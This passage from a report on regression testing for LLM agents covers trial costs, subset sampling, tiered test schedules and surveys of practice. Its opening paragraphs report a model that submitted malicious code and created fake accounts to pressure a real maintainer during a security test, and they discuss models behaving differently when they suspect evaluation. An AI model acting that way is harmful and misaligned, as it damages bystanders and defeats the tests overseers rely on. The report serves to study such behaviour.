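A correct grader can still give a misleading result if the agent behaves differently under test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools to see what this and other models would do (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 kept attacking even after the researchers added extensive evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays.

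Opus 5.5 also said more often in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and models that said this generally didn't attack. The researchers think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of being tested.

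The replay can't show whether a model has become safer or behaves well only when it suspects a test, because both would produce the same result. A model's remarks about being tested don't settle the question either, since it might mention a test and still act as it would anywhere else, or recognise one without mentioning it. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust any conclusion. They recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

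A model upgrade can raise a regression suite's pass rate without improving how the agent treats customers. The refund agent's developer can check for this by comparing test and live conversations on any rule that code can grade. If the new model skips the identity check in 1% of test conversations but 6% of live ones, the suite overstates how well the agent follows that rule. The model may recognise that it is being tested, or the test cases may be unrealistic. She can partly distinguish these causes by rebuilding live conversations as test cases and seeing whether the gap closes.

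## Can a suite be affordable and stay useful?

Reliable verdicts take many trials, and every live trial costs money. Bhardwaj gives the example of a team with 50 test scenarios that runs each one 100 times, roughly the number needed to detect a ten-point fall in a scenario's pass rate. One regression check then takes 5,000 agent runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, the check costs $25,000 to $75,000.

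Those prices are assumptions. In another example from the same paper, a customer support agent costs $0.15 a run, which brings the 5,000 runs down to $750. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, but they were very short. The price depends mostly on the model and how long the agent works, so a refund conversation is probably much cheaper than an hour of programming.

The team can also reduce the number of runs by judging groups of scenarios instead of each scenario separately. If it groups the 50 scenarios into five slices, it can detect a ten-point fall in any slice with about 100 trials per slice, or 500 runs in total instead of 5,000.

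| | Runs | At $0.03 | At $0.15 | At $5 | At $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each scenario once | 50 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $250 | $750 |
| 100 trials per slice | 500 | $15 | $75 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 100 trials per scenario | 5,000 | $150 | $750 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

These figures assume that the team compares the new version with a fixed threshold. Running the old version too, without pairing the results, takes about four times as many trials in total, because there are two versions to run and each needs about twice as many trials.

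Bhardwaj claims that the $750 check could cost $11.10, but much of the saving comes from testing less. The cheaper check covers 35 of the 50 scenarios using only stored traces, which can't show what a new prompt does. For the other 15, it runs the real model four times and a cheaper model 14 times. Using the cheaper model works only if a change affects both models in the same way, and Ma and colleagues' toxicity experiment showed that the best prompt for one model may not be the best for another.

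Writing the cases can cost more than running them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 20 teams interviewed with agents in use, two had needed months to collect and label their test data.

### Running part of the suite

An analytics agent at Meta answers questions about data for tens of thousands of people a month. Its developers test it constantly, but one full run of its main suite, 519 questions written by internal analysts, takes about three hours. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, Yining She and Lei Lin examined how closely a subset of the questions could reproduce the full suite's pass rate.

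The study used 574 past runs collected over 52 days. It calibrated the methods on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested them on the 287 later runs. This order matters because a developer choosing questions today knows only how earlier versions performed.

The simplest method, random sampling, runs a random selection of questions and reports their pass rate. A second method reuses the usual verdict for any question that almost always passed or almost always failed in the past week, and runs only the rest.

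The third method uses a fixed subset that covers the whole range of difficulty. It estimates each question's difficulty with the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. If a version of the agent has ability $\theta$ and a question has difficulty $\beta$, the probability of a pass is

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

The predicted chance of success on a question is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two units higher. The researchers sorted all 519 questions by difficulty, divided them into 100 groups of about equal size and took the middle question from each. They used the same 100 questions in every later run. They could also use the statistical model to predict the verdicts on the questions they left out.

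Adaptive selection, the fourth method, chooses questions during the run. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the agent's ability and picks the question whose verdict is hardest to predict (predicted pass probability closest to 50%). The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each estimate and the pass rate of the full run.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
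|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed subset, with predictions for the rest | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive selection | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |

A more complex form of adaptive selection, which models the agent as having several abilities instead of one, did even better, with errors of 1.97 points at 100 questions and 1.03 at 200. The fixed subset was modestly more accurate than random sampling, which would need about 260 questions to match the fixed subset's accuracy at 200.

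Reusing old verdicts was the least accurate method. Its error was 1.54 points even when it ran 69% of the questions, while random sampling had an error of 0.93 points when it ran 67%. One likely reason is that the method counts a question that passes 97% of the time as a certain pass, and these errors don't cancel out if most reused verdicts are passes.

Meta nevertheless deployed the fixed subset, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Adaptive selection must wait for each answer before choosing the next question, but Meta's system runs questions in parallel. With a fixed subset, developers also know the workload in advance and can compare two versions question by question. On 299 runs of five other families of agents, the 200-question subset had an error of 1.47 points without recalibration, compared with 1.86 for random sampling.

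She and Lin warn that they measured errors in the overall score and the ranking of runs, but not how many regressions a subset would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. An error of 1.4 points applies to one run, so if the errors in two runs were independent, the estimated difference between two versions would be off by about two points on average. Using the same questions for both versions should reduce this error, but a three-point regression could still be hard to detect.

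A subset can also leave out the cases that matter most. If five of the 519 cases covered identity checks, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about a third of the time. Adaptive selection might be worse, because it skips cases predicted to pass. The refund agent's developer should therefore always run every case about identity checks or private data, and sample only from the rest.

The researchers recommend recalibrating after any major change to the model, prompt or tools, and periodically running the full suite to check the estimate. But a developer most needs to know whether the agent has got worse after a major change, so she should run the full suite then and keep the subset for smaller edits.

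### A schedule in tiers

Developers can run cheap tests often and expensive ones rarely. Kohl and colleagues adapt software engineering's test pyramid, which has many small, fast tests at the bottom and a few slow tests of the whole system at the top. Bhardwaj similarly recommends cheaper methods for routine CI and a fixed number of trials before a release.

For the refund agent's 200 cases, a schedule might look like this:

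| When | What runs | Live runs | At $0.15 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every commit | Tests of tools, routing and context handling with recorded or scripted replies | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Every change to a prompt, tool description or setting | Five strict cases ten times each, and 50 others once | 100 | $15 | $500 |
| Every night | All 200 cases once | 200 | $30 | $1,000 |
| Before a release or model upgrade | All 200 cases five times, with the old and new versions | 2,000 | $300 | $10,000 |

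In a month with 20 prompt changes and two releases, this comes to 12,000 live runs, which cost $1,800 at the lower price and $60,000 at the higher one. Half of the runs are nightly, so a team with an expensive agent could save about $26,000 a month by running the full suite weekly instead, but an unannounced change by the provider might go unnoticed for a week.

The tests on every commit replay recorded model replies, so they can't detect a change in what the model does. They also miss many faults in ordinary code. In the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues examined, the projects' tests caught between 4% and 71% of the faults planted in code that handles model output. Tests from the researchers' own generator detected only 43 of 250 past bugs, while those from the best general-purpose generator detected two.

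The tests on each prompt change can find a large drop or frequent violations of a strict rule. But 50 ordinary cases are too few to detect a fall from 90% to 80% reliably, since even the paired comparison needs about 137. If the agent breaks a strict rule in 1% of trials, the 50 strict trials will probably show no violation. CASPER's ranking of slices could help the developer decide where to add trials.

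The nightly run covers every slice and can reveal changes that nobody on the team made, but it still runs each case only once. If the team merged eight changes that day, the developer also has to work out which one caused a drop. She can test the version with only the first four changes and keep halving the remaining candidates, but because outputs vary, each step needs repeated trials.

Even the release run can't find a failure that none of its 200 cases covers. Anthropic compares layers of testing to slices of Swiss cheese, where the next slice may stop a failure that slips through a hole in the one before. The three live tiers in this schedule all use the same cases, so they miss many of the same failures. The team therefore also needs to monitor real conversations.

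### How a suite loses its value

Anthropic calls a suite saturated once the agent passes every solvable case, and gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review tools. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't impress Qodo at first because the company's tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model had improved on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built a new set of tests for agents. Scores also mislead as they approach 100%, because only the hardest cases remain and a large improvement in the model may raise the score by just a few points.

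A test case can also become wrong when the policy changes. Suppose a human must approve refunds above 100 euros, and the shop raises that limit to 150. A test that expects the agent to hand a 120-euro request to a human will then fail when the agent correctly handles the request itself. The person who changes the policy should update the expected result in the same pull request, so that nobody changes the agent to satisfy the old test.

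What customers ask about also changes. If a quarter of refund requests now involve gift cards but only two of the 200 cases do, the overall pass rate is a poor measure of the service customers get. Anthropic warns that such a suite can create false confidence. The developer can compare the suite with a random sample of recent conversations every month or so and add cases for the types of request it underrepresents.

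Developers can also tune their prompts to the suite without meaning to. Suppose the developer tries 20 wordings that would each satisfy 90% of customers, and keeps the one that scores best on the 200 cases. If the scores vary independently, the best will be around 94% by luck. She may then mistake a normal 90% on new cases for a regression. She may also add sentences that fix conversations in the suite but do little for similar ones, as happened in He's experiment with rewritten instructions.

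Machine-learning researchers guard against this with held-out cases, which they don't look at while making changes. The refund agent's developer could set aside 50 of her 200 cases and run them only before a release. If the agent does much better on the other 150, she has probably tuned the prompt to them. With so few held-out cases, though, a gap of less than about ten points could be due to chance, so she should look at the pattern over several releases.

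A held-out case stops being held out once a developer reads its trace and edits the prompt to fix the failure. The developer should then move the case to the visible suite and replace it with a new one from recent traffic. Cases from severe past failures belong in the visible suite from the start because they need to run on every relevant change.

### Which cases to retire

Dropping cases that are unlikely to flip, as Kübler and colleagues advise, would save money but also remove the tests of severe failures that the agent has stopped making. The Meta data show that even very stable verdicts can change. In its most cautious setting, the reuse method reused a verdict only if it had been the same in every run of the past week. It did so for 95 of the 519 questions (about 18%), and the estimated pass rate was still off by 0.81 percentage points on average, which corresponds to roughly four wrong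 verdicts among the 95.

The decision should therefore depend on how much harm the failure would cause. Running the identity-check case ten times costs $1.50 at the lower price, which is little compared with refunding a stranger, even if the case catches only one regression in several years. A case that checks whether the agent uses the customer's first name can move to the nightly run after months of passes, or leave the suite.

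A developer can remove some cases even if the original failure was severe. If the refund tool now can't run without an identity check, a deterministic test of the tool can replace most of the live trials, though she should keep a few to see how the agent handles a blocked call. She can also merge near-copies of one conversation. To check whether a case is redundant, she can restore the old fault in a test copy and see whether the remaining cases catch it. She should record why she removed a case and keep the file so she can restore it later.

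Anthropic tried several ways of dividing this work and found it most effective to have a dedicated team own the testing infrastructure, while product teams and experts in the field write most of the cases and run them. It also encourages salespeople and customer-support managers to contribute cases, using a coding agent to prepare the pull request. A small shop without a dedicated team can make one person responsible for the suite and ask the staff who handle refunds to review the expected results. If a test blocks a prompt change, someone other than the author of that change should approve any edit to the test.

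### How far developers do this

Research on current practice is patchy, and two studies from 2025 that often seem relevant contain little about regression testing. In *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, Li, Masri and colleagues (2025) examined 24,800 prompts from 92 repositories. They found spelling errors in 55% of the prompts and exact duplicates among 10%, and recommend automated quality checks like those in CI. But they did not check whether anyone tested the prompts. They also excluded repositories that contained source code or were created after 2023, and eight repositories supplied 91% of the prompts.

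*Testing the Untestable* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by students in 21 teams who had built applications on language models for a university course. Most often, the students tried different inputs by hand and examined the results. Fewer teams wrote automated tests, and those tests mainly checked the code around the model. The course covered software testing, so lack of instruction doesn't fully explain the reliance on manual checks. However, a one-semester project gives students little reason to protect old behaviour from later changes.

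Larger studies of open-source projects are more informative. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into deterministic parts such as tools and workflows, while prompts appeared in only about 1% of test functions. The 1% is a share of tests, not of projects, and the study looked at unit tests, so it could have missed live suites that developers keep elsewhere.

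*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 popular agent projects. It found conventional tests in 87% and some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test in 50%. Only 5% had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker uses text in a web page or file to trick the agent into following their instructions. The study counted files in each repository, so its figures don't show whether the tests work or how often anyone runs them.

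Companies that use agents seem to rely heavily on people. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, and 15 of them had no curated set of test tasks with expected outputs. Those 15 relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the 31 practitioners who answered a separate survey question, 74% said that people checked the agent's outputs and 52% said they used judge models, with some using both. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and caution against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. One interviewed team kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break its agent's workflows.
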